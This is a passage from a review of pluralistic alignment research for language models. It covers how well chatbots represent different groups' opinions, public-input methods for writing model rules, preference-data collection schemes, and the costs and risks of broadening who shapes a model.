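| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models. It moved GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 0.261, but brought them only 0.073 closer to those of the people concerned.

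Prediction measures what a model knows about a country. A question asked in Arabic by someone in Jordan matches the first condition, where the average gain was close to zero or negative. The gains from naming a country were concentrated on prominent subjects such as religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Steering can also overshoot. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond, so its error went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. Steering also nearly eliminated the answer "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose. To catch this kind of stereotyping, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly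 differ, because a faithful model's answers to them should barely change when it is steered.

### Counting the views in an answer

Overton pluralism needs a list of the views that people hold, and two measures:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people hold four views on moderation. An answer that presents three of them, along with three that almost nobody holds, has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 0.5. Without the validity measure, a model could raise its score by adding far-fetched opinions.

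*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models cover different viewpoints by surveying 1,208 Americans, recruited to match the country on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of 60 questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A model covers a group's viewpoint if the group rates the model's answer at least 4 on average.

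On gun control, participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would cover two of the six views, for a score of 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it and would give 0.66. The unweighted version fits the definition of Overton pluralism better, but it gives a view with a few supporters as much weight as the majority's.

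The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, had average unweighted scores of 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. An answer that satisfied just the largest group on each question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, which only DeepSeek V3 exceeded. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them. These figures depend on a cutoff, as does the 41% match that Zhang and colleagues calculated, but the ranking of the models was stable when Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied their cutoff.

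An answer can seem neutral but have low coverage if it takes a vague middle position that represents few people. Among the seven models measured on both, those with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted (r = −0.41), but a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance with so few models.

Studies like this are expensive to repeat, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings from their written opinions and their ratings of other answers. The resulting scores ranked the models much as the participants' own ratings did, with a correlation of 0.88. The predictions are good enough for choosing which models to study in full, but developers may be tempted to rely on them alone. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* used a judge model in this way to evaluate a model trained to present more views.

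Another approach takes people's views from existing discussions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Answers included fewer of the claims when users revealed their own beliefs, which a survey question without context would not show. The reference population is Reddit commenters, who are disproportionately male. During peer review, the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

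### Whether survey answers predict ordinary behaviour

Most of these measures assume that a model's choice among lettered options reveals something stable about the model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner challenged this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), finding that models often favoured an option because of its letter or position. When they randomised the order, the models gave the options closer to equal probabilities, and seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

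Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held under changes in option order and wording. This makes chance effects a less likely explanation, but a model that gives all options nearly equal probability would also produce a stable ranking of groups. This objection is stronger for a model like ada than for text-davinci-003, which often gave one option nearly all the probability.

Röttger and colleagues questioned the use of forced-choice questions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Models changed their answers when the researchers stopped forcing them to pick an option, and changed them again when allowed to write freely. Users seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so forced-choice results may be a poor guide to the answers users receive.

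In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested how much the method of questioning affects the results. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models, varying whether a model explained itself before answering and whether it gave its most probable text or a random sample of its possible texts. For each question, he took the squared difference between the model's average answer and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference between two countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

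With explanations, a Mistral model was only 0.022 from Americans when its text was sampled randomly, about as close as another Western country. When it produced its most probable text instead, the distance was 0.188, larger than the distance between any two of the countries. A researcher could therefore call the model typical of the West or unlike any country in the comparison, depending on this one setting.

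Even the setting with the best match did not combine opinions the way people do. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured such links between answers across people and across repeated runs of the model. Mistral's average answers were plausible, but its pattern of links was at a distance of 1.62 from that of Americans, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the patterns of two countries. Libovický recommends using explanations, dozens of samples and several measures, including one for the links between answers.

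Refusals can also distort a comparison. In the prediction test by Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini gave a usable answer to 79% of questions and GPT-5.4 to 97%. Their average gains from steering on those questions were almost equal (0.075 and 0.073). If steering brought no gain on the questions they declined, the averages over all questions would be about 0.059 and 0.071. Dropping refusals without reporting them would therefore favor a model that avoids difficult questions.

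Developers can also train a model specifically to score well on OpinionQA. Jo's small model matched public opinion more closely after training on OpinionQA's own survey results, but in a parallel experiment with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, similar training reduced the model's creative ability. Santurkar and colleagues warned against optimising indiscriminately for their score and described OpinionQA as a probe for finding problems.

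### What a usable audit would report

If a developer claims that its chatbot represents a country's adults on social media moderation, an audit should first state which kind of pluralism the claim concerns and how the survey behind it selected people. Wu and Bodhwani's minimum standard also includes how the researchers collected human judgments and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure they used to test the claim. Wu and Bodhwani also ask for the number of respondents and the uncertainty for every subgroup.

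For the training data, the audit would report each supplier's share of the comparisons and whether the suppliers used the same people or the same judge models. It would also report how many people gave ratings, how many judgments each person made, which groups were missing, and how much weighting reduced precision. The developer already has most of this information.

For the finished model, the audit would report the exact version, the prompts, the order of the answer options, the number of samples and the refusal rate. Members of the public would also need to judge the model's answers to questions in the form users ask them, because a good survey score may not mean that those answers are representative.

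The main result could then fit in a few lines. For example, a chatbot might score 0.85 against a survey of 3,000 adults, while giving every option equal probability would score 0.83. It might score 0.71 for the worst-served group, with 240 respondents and a margin of error of 0.03, and decline to answer 12% of the questions. Readers could then see that the model does little better than guessing and serves one group considerably worse, which they couldn't tell from the 0.85 alone.

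## Methods for drawing on more people and communities

An audit may show that a chatbot serves one group much worse than others, or that nobody from that group rated its answers. More varied candidate responses can't make up for leaving people out, so researchers have looked for ways to include them. Their methods can spread participation, authority or both. Participation means supplying input, such as a preference or a proposed rule. Authority means deciding what happens to that input, and a company can keep all of that power even when it asks a million people for advice.

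| Method | Who contributes | What the input changes | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input into written rules | A recruited sample | A constitution or specification | The developer |
| Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition | People whose preferences models predict badly | Labels for training | The developer, who sets the priorities |
| Federated learning | Groups that keep their own data | A shared model | Whoever runs the server |
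| Modular Pluralism | People who wrote a community's texts | Comments that a larger model combines | Whoever chooses the communities and their weights |
| Local alignment | The people who will use the model | Their own version of a model | The community, if it controls that version |

### Writing rules with the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained what they believe was the first language model with rules drawn from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023,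 so the filter may have removed a large minority of the public.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that a constitution can't put into effect, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

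Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70, so a little under half of the 275 statements qualified. A statement could reach the cutoff with about 85% support in each group. A statement with unanimous support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.70 and fail.

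Both groups have equal influence on the score whatever their size, so a small group can block a rule that most participants want. This protects a minority from rules it rejects but doesn't let it obtain a rule that only its members want. The scores are also imprecise because each statement received only about 140 votes on average. If the two groups were equally large, each group's support would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, enough to move many statements across the cutoff.

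The researchers merged similar statements, then reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas appeared in both documents. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

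The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the model with Anthropic's constitution on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and it did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two equally helpful. They slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic hired these raters through Surge AI, so their ratings do not show whether the people who voted on the rules would have liked the result.

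The public constitution made the model's answers on OpinionQA 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. People's views on an issue differ from their views on how a chatbot should handle it. Participants asked for an impartial chatbot, which won't answer a poll as a voter would. Public rules can therefore make a model more acceptable to people but worse at distributional pluralism.

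Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models. The company's own staff wrote the constitution it adopted in January 2026.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts for which people might reasonably want different responses. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three responses that reflected different opinions and added one from GPT-4o.

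Participants judged responses rather than the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document, and people agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranker had already learned from human preference data. Its agreement with people may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. Having the same model rank the responses without the document would show how much of the agreement the document accounts for.

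Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements. A reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they raised the ranker's agreement with participants. A researcher also read the participants' explanations and drafted changes by hand. The researcher could notice points the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

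OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists new guidance on political content among the changes. It identifies tailored political content and erotica as the areas where OpenAI did not follow the participants. Proposals that affected the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to be adopted. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

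The exercise measured agreement with a document, not how a model behaved after the revision. It could still have a larger practical effect than Anthropic's experiment, because OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide the training of its products. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback mechanism. But the 2025 exercise focused on preferences that participants shared. For questions that divide people, OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for different value systems.

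### Choosing whose preferences to collect

Human feedback is expensive, so some developers collect it for a few comparisons and use a model to predict people's preferences in the rest. Models predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', so the training data contains more errors about those people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which comparisons to put to people.

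A small model first reads a person's profile and estimates the probability p that this person prefers one response to another. Three larger models estimate the same probability, and q is their average. The expected error of the small model's label is

s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

When p is 0.9, s is 0.09 if q is also 0.9, and 0.57 if q is 0.3. A human label is therefore most useful where the small model is confident and the larger models disagree with it.

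WAPA then takes into account who would benefit. In its prioritised setting, the value of putting a comparison to a person is roughly proportional to

s × w × (U + 0.5)^(−6)

Here U is the current quality of that person's labels (1 minus their average expected error), and w is a weight the developer chooses. Members of a favoured group have twice the weight of other people. The last factor gives somebody with a U of 0.75 about 1.6 times the priority of somebody with a U of 0.85. The algorithm picks the most valuable comparison, updates that person's U, and repeats until it reaches the limit on human labels.

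Ding and colleagues limited human labels to 20% of comparisons. In one of their four main datasets, average label quality was 81.9% with no human labels, 85.5% when they chose the comparisons for people to label at random, and 90.2% when they chose them with WAPA. For the worst-served tenth of people, the figures were 77.1%, 81.8% and 87.1%. When they trained models on the mixed labels with DPO, WAPA recovered 75 to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought, across the four datasets. The best rival method recovered 50 to 59%.

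However, WAPA led that rival by 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points, which implies that replacing every AI label with a true one would have improved the trained model's predictions by only about one or two points.

The results also support asking useful questions more than giving certain people priority. In two of the collections, four different priority settings changed the trained model's results by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37. In three of the four, the worst-served tenth had slightly poorer labels in the prioritised setting than with equal weights, because the favoured group, a random tenth of the people, had taken labels that others needed more.

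The training experiments used role-play data about fictional personas, whose profiles and preferences are both synthetic, and the researchers simulated asking a person by revealing a hidden label. The 75 to 86% figure therefore comes from comparing a small model's guesses with synthetic labels. Real people may contradict themselves, decline to answer or be hard to reach. Thirteen human raters compared some of the trained models' written responses, judging what would suit a fictional persona. On average, they ranked WAPA's responses about as high as those of a model trained on every true label, but they placed the fully labelled model first more often.

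WAPA also works only if the larger models predict people's preferences better than the small one does. If all four share a stereotype, they may all assign a probability of 0.9 to somebody preferring one response when that person prefers the other. WAPA would then estimate the error at 0.09 when it is really 0.81, and would probably never ask that person. This is a realistic worry because models' errors correlate. In the collection described above, selecting with full knowledge of the labels would have raised average quality to 96.7% with the same number of human labels, so WAPA's estimates still miss many of the worst errors.

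### Training on data that stays with each group

Some groups may want to influence a model without handing over their data. Federated learning offers them a way to do so, because each group trains a copy of the model itself and shares only the result. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, applied it to a preference predictor, a small model that sees a few of a group's survey answers and estimates how the group would answer other questions. The groups were countries in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Each round of training has four steps:

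1. The server sends every group the predictor's current parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
2. Each group takes some of its own questions and answers as examples and trains its copy to predict its answers to other questions.
3. Each group sends its copy's new parameters to the server. The questions and answers stay with the group.
4. The server averages the parameters and begins the next round with the result.

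The average in the last step is

new parameters = sum over groups of (n_g / n) × θ_g

where θ_g stands for the parameters from group g, n_g is the number of records that the group holds, and n is the total for all groups. Suppose three groups hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and their copies have set one of the parameters to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The server's average is 0.33. With equal weights it would be 0.5, considerably closer to the smallest group's value. The formula counts records and not people, so a country where pollsters asked many questions has more influence than a more populous country where they asked few.

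Srewa and colleagues tested the federated predictor on countries left out of training. Its alignment score was about 4% better than that of a predictor trained centrally on all the data, and its accuracy varied about as much across countries. It also needed 46% fewer training rounds, but probably no less computation, because each group trained for six passes per round, compared with one in the central version. The extra passes may also explain some of its advantage.

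Keeping data local does not guarantee privacy either. Srewa and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from the parameters that groups share. The researchers simulated the groups by dividing up existing survey results, so no country took part.

The finished predictor can help to train a chatbot. In later work, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, had a language model answer survey questions, and each simulated group scored the answers with the predictor and its own data. The server received only the scores, which it had to combine into one reward. A plain average treats all groups alike, while taking the lowest score, in the spirit of MaxMin-RLHF, ignores every group except the worst-served. APPA gives each group a weight proportional to

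exp((1 − h_g)/0.1)

where h_g is a running average of the group's past scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose one group's scores have been steady at 0.8 and another's at 0.6. A small improvement for the second group then raises the reward about eleven times as much as the same improvement for the first. However, the server returns to a plain average once the groups' scores are similar enough, and scores of 0.8 and 0.7 on every question pass APPA's test. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) describes an earlier version by the same team with a looser threshold, which even scores of 0.8 and 0.45 would pass. A badly served group could thus lose its extra weight because of a threshold that only the server's operator chose.

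With APPA, the worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than with averaging, but the advantage varied a lot. When the groups were countries and the models had to predict the distribution of answers, averaging did nearly as well as APPA for the two larger models (2 and 3 billion parameters) and much worse only for the smallest. With American demographic groups, taking the lowest score gave the smallest model a better average result than APPA did (0.82 compared with 0.78). The tests also compared the models with the predictor's estimates rather than directly with survey answers, so a group that the predictor misjudges could look well served.

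Groups in such a system control their data and could withdraw it. They do not control the questions, the starting model or the weights.

### Combining models of communities

Feng and colleagues proposed Modular Pluralism in 2024. It uses several small models, each trained on texts from a different community. When a user asks a question, each small model comments on it, and a larger model combines the comments. Wu and Bodhwani give it as an example of a single system that can support more than one kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, the larger model summarises all the comments. For steerable pluralism, it relies on the comment from the community that best fits the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism, it estimates the probability of each answer given each comment, then averages the estimates, weighted, for example, by each community's share of the population.

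The design makes it fairly easy to add a community that the larger model represents badly, because this requires only a new small model and no retraining of the larger one. The contributors are the people who wrote the texts, and most of them would not know they had contributed. Whoever builds the system decides which communities to include, which texts represent them, and how much each one counts.

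Jo objects that the method relies on a strong, hard-to-test assumption that each small model represents its community well. Suppose two communities make up 60% and 40% of a country, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour moderating social media. The correct overall share is 56%. If the texts for the first community come mostly from activists, its model may estimate support at 95%, and the system will then report 65% overall. Correct population weights can't fix this error, and people outside the community may not notice it.

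Shetty and colleagues (2025) built VITAL, a collection of healthcare questions on which cultures and religions differ, and found that existing pluralistic methods, including Modular Pluralism, did not accommodate those differences well. Health is a difficult case because a small model trained on a community's news or online discussions may have seen little about that community's views on, for example, organ donation.

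### Open pools and local control

Open pools let anyone contribute feedback, but the examples so far give no reason to expect volunteers to be more representative than paid raters. OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly male and Chatbot Arena's are largely anonymous, while PRISM's paid British and American samples came much closer to the census. Many paid groups are unrepresentative too, so the recruitment method probably matters more than the pay. However, these examples differ in many other ways. A fair test would recruit volunteers and paid raters for the same task and compare both groups with a national survey.

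The stronger argument for open pools is that they give communities more control. Anyone can inspect and reuse OpenAssistant's data, so a community that finds it isn't represented can add its own judgments and train a model on the result. Peter and Devlin also point to WikiBench, a project in which Wikipedia's community curates data for AI and records where its members disagree.

Peter and Devlin argue that wider participation is not enough. Few institutions can afford to train a large model, and these few also decide what counts as helpful or harmful. Their models spread these judgments to a very large audience and make them seem normal, which strengthens the institutions further. Inviting more people to give feedback leaves these institutions in control. Paid annotators also tend to give answers they think the client expects, so hiring a more diverse group may not produce more diverse judgments.

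Peter and Devlin propose instead that alignment should start from a particular use and the people it affects, leave room for conflicting views, and give those people real influence over training and evaluation. They contrast an application that advises voters with a character in a video game. No single set of rules for a general-purpose chatbot would suit both, because a voting adviser that omits a party's position could mislead people about an election, whereas players may want a game character with one strong outlook.

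Peter and Devlin support their case with political theory and examples rather than an experiment comparing centrally and locally aligned models. Local control also has limits. A community that adapts an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, starts from that model's default values, and a reward model built on the same base may share those values. Communities also contain minorities, and a few confident members may end up speaking for everyone. Peter and Devlin do not claim that complete community ownership should always be the goal.

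By their account, most attempts at participation are consultations, in which people give input but cannot influence the final model. The number of participants has little to do with this. In one of their examples, 44 people discussed rules for AI in small groups. They were well paid and had time to debate, but they had no more authority than the 1,002 people who voted on Polis.

A developer could share authority without giving up its model by promising in advance to adopt every proposal that reaches a stated level of support, or to publish its reasons for each refusal. The participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* had something close to this for the experimental model, since their votes largely determined its rules, but they had no such power over the Claude models that Anthropic sold.

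## What broader input costs and when central control is defended

Asking more people for feedback takes more money and time. It can also make the feedback less consistent, easier to manipulate and more likely to expose private information about the people who gave it, and it can make it less clear who is responsible for the finished model. These drawbacks are the main arguments for leaving control with one developer, but some are much weaker than others.

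### Money and time

Zhang and colleagues hired Community Alignment's raters through a data-labelling platform, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people in each of 20 countries, and each person spends one hour on training and two hours comparing answers.

| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 60,000 hours at $28 or $90 | $1.7 million | $5.4 million |
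| Vendor's share | 35% of the vendor's bill | $0.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Translation and checks | 20% on top of the bill | $0.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Total | | $3.1 million | $10.0 million |

Only the hourly rates come from Community Alignment. The vendor's share is close to what Mercor reportedly keeps, and the other figures are illustrative. PRISM's median participant made 19 comparisons in about 70 minutes, or about 16 an hour. At that pace, the 20,000 raters would produce 640,000 comparisons, nearly three times as many as Community Alignment contains.

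A large developer can afford this. Mercor's contractors together earn more than $4 million a day, so even the higher total is less than three days of their pay. A university or a small language community may not be able to afford it. A group that makes up 2% of a country would also still have only about 20 raters. Reaching 200 through random recruitment would require a sample ten times as large. Targeted recruitment would require only 180 more people, but the developer has to know which group to look for.

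A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between more people and more comparisons from each. If recruiting and training a person costs *a* and a comparison costs *c*, the cheapest number of comparisons per person for estimating an average is

√((a/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. At $60 an hour, training costs $60 and a comparison $3.75, so the best number is 12 if ρ is 0.1 and 40 if ρ is 0.01. Community Alignment's median rater made 67 comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues also wanted enough data per person to study models that adapt to individuals.

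Collecting feedback can be quick. Community Alignment's raters worked in two waves in 2025, lasting 26 and 19 days. But the expense recurs, because a newly trained model may produce kinds of answers that earlier raters never saw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists repeated data collection as a remedy, so a developer who often releases new models must keep paying for new ratings or rely on old ones.

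### Agreement between raters

Fewer raters are needed when people agree. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, roughly 7 raters are enough to establish the majority preference with 95% confidence. If only 55% prefer it, this takes roughly 380. A developer who recruits people with differing values will face more of these close splits.

Varied raters can also have preferences that no single score can represent. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so any set of scores contradicts at least one majority. Dong, Yu and Poupart point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that whether this conflict arises also depends on which answers a reward model can tell apart. A model that treats A and B as the same answer would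 avoid the conflict but lose a difference that people cared about.

These drawbacks are real, but agreement among raters is a sensible target only for some questions. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that agreement is a reasonable check when raters are trying to match a standard, such as a fact or the company's policy, but the wrong one when they represent a population, because a divided population should give divided ratings. Coyne also suspects that unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

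Zhang and colleagues told their raters to give only their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. They used a training phase, attention tests and human reviews of the raters' written explanations to check whether raters were careful, not whether they agreed. This keeps careful raters who disagree with the others, and Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment suggested that such raters' judgments may be useful.

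Statistical corrections for careless raters can remove dissent. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a number, β, for how closely their choices follow a shared reward. Someone who consistently holds minority values can receive the same low β as someone who clicks at random. If the developer then gives low-β raters less weight, both lose influence.

### Expertise

A wide range of opinion can't replace knowledge on factual questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and recommends expert labels and fact-checking. More raters help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 independent raters each have a 60% chance of recognising the correct dose of a medicine, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a persuasive error lowers each rater's chance to 40%, that figure falls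 to about 2%.

Expertise has limits, though. A pharmacologist knows which doses are dangerous but has no special authority over how much risk an informed patient should accept. Experts may also overlook harms they never experience. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know. He concludes that a panel looking for harms needs a wide range of members, which is different from matching each group's share of the population. A proportional panel of 100 would include only one person from a group that makes up 1% of a country, and that person could easily miss a harm.

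### Safety rules for everyone

Some safeguards have to be in every version of a model, because a person seeking help to build weapons needs to find only one version that lacks them. If twenty communities each maintain their own version, and each version has an independent 5% chance of lacking such a safeguard, there is a 64% chance that at least one version lacks it.

This argument supports a short list of uniform rules, but it doesn't justify treating everything a company calls harmful uniformly. Peter and Devlin object that a model intended for every purpose has no standard conditions of use, which makes its harms hard to define or measure. They cite a project by Aakanksha and colleagues, who paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 harmful prompts and comment on local forms of harm. A developer could use such material to add protections its own staff would have missed.

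Deciding what belongs on the short list is harder. In its 2025 consultation, for example, OpenAI did not follow participants' preferences on erotica and tailored political content. When a developer calls a rule a safety rule, it takes that rule out of public control, so the developer needs to show what serious harm the rule prevents.

### Organised manipulation

When feedback can change a widely used model, people have a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied the potential damage in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their mathematical model assumes that each rater's reward depends on features of an answer and that the developer wants the highest average reward. They proved that raters can gain by lying under existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF. Under another method, a single dishonest rater can make the result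 almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Removing every incentive for raters to lie can also lower the average reward. In the worst case, any method without such incentives achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, where k is the number of raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting. A rule that nobody can gain by manipulating must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second fails when both options are nearly worthless to everyone.

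As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's reward separately and take the median weight for each feature. Suppose 99 raters give directness a weight of 1, and one claims 101. The average doubles to 2, but the median stays at 1. Under further assumptions, including that the developer can adjust each feature independently, raters gain little by lying.

The median also limits the influence of honest minorities. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is 0. A developer who adopts the median for security may therefore give up some pluralism.

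Recruiting participants at random can protect against campaigns with less harm to minorities. On an open voting site, a campaign supported by 0.1% of a country could supply a fifth of the votes. In a random sample of 3,000 adults, it would have about three members. Developers also need to limit how much anyone can contribute on one topic. If honest comparisons about a topic make up 2% of a dataset, false comparisons making up another 5% could outnumber them by five to two. Somebody has to run the sampling and check that nobody takes part twice, which is a good reason for central organisation, but not for letting the organiser decide what the model should say.

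### Privacy of raters

Several methods that protect minority views require knowing which judgments came from the same person, or which groups that person belongs to. Zhang and colleagues told raters not to include names, addresses or other identifying details, but also invited them to discuss topics such as religion, family, relationships and politics. The median rater completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. An acquaintance might recognise someone from details scattered across that many conversations, even without a name.

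Anonymity makes manipulation easier, because a developer who knows nothing about the contributors can't tell whether one person has several accounts. An independent recruiter could check identities and give the developer only a random code and a few broad group labels for each rater. Broad labels protect raters' privacy but can hide small groups, such as a religious minority recorded as "other". Federated training also offers some privacy protection but doesn't guarantee it. Privacy is therefore a reason to separate the people who know raters' identities from the people who train the model, and a single company in control of both would find it harder to do this convincingly.

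### Responsibility for the result

If one company writes the rules, chooses the raters and trains the model, it can't easily blame anyone else for dangerous advice. Coyne counts this in favour of using raters only to extend the developer's judgment. If raters supply independent evidence or have authority of their own, the developer has a reason not to overrule them, and responsibility may be spread so widely that nobody answers for the harm.

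A company can also evade responsibility by advertising that experts or the public made the decisions, although it kept much of the power itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering." Publishing who made each decision, and who could have overruled it, would make this harder.

Sharing authority need not remove the developer's responsibility. Coyne compares raters who have authority with an independent agency that a government creates. A company could similarly accept participants' decisions on some questions and still answer for how it designed the process, tested the model and chose to release it.

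### The claimed trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that the tension between these aims is unavoidable. According to their "alignment trilemma", no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time. They define the three properties as follows:

- **Representativeness:** A model π is ε-representative if |average of V_h(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε. Here V_h(π) is the value of the model to person h, the average covers the whole population, and V̂(π) is the estimate of that average from the reward model.
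- **Tractability:** The data and computation required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required.
- **Robustness:** A model is δ-robust if its average value to people stays above a set minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when conditions change or someone attacks it.

The first definition measures the error in an estimated average and does not measure Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. If everyone values a model at 0.1 out of 1 and the reward model estimates 0.1, the model counts as perfectly representative. It also counts as perfectly representative if half the population values it at 1, the other half values it at 0, and the estimate is 0.5.

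Estimating one such average is also fairly easy. For one fixed model and values between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of randomly sampled people that guarantees an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The formula doesn't include population size, so the same number is enough for a city or the whole world. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement for global representation at 10 million to 100 million samples.

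Training needs more than one average because the developer must choose among many possible models and use the chosen one in many contexts. The number of models has surprisingly little effect on how many people are needed. Guaranteeing the same precision for a million models at once requires about 87,500 people, if each person's value for every model is known. The number of contexts can increase the requirement much more. If each of 1,000 combinations of language and topic needs its own estimate, the total is 18.4 million judgments, which falls within the range Sahoo and colleagues give. Accepting an error of 0.05 would reduce the total to about 740,000.

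Sahoo and colleagues also claim that the computation needed to achieve both representativeness and robustness grows in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions that describe a context. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^15 possible contexts. Treating each one separately would be infeasible, but a reward model can apply some of what it learns in one context to others. Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the bound, but they only sketch the argument. As printed, the bound also shrinks as the population grows, although they argue that larger populations make the problem harder.

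Sahoo and colleagues also say that RLHF typically uses 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but even PRISM has more than 27,000, and HH and Community Alignment have far more. That range is closer to the number of raters in PRISM and Community Alignment than to the number of comparisons.

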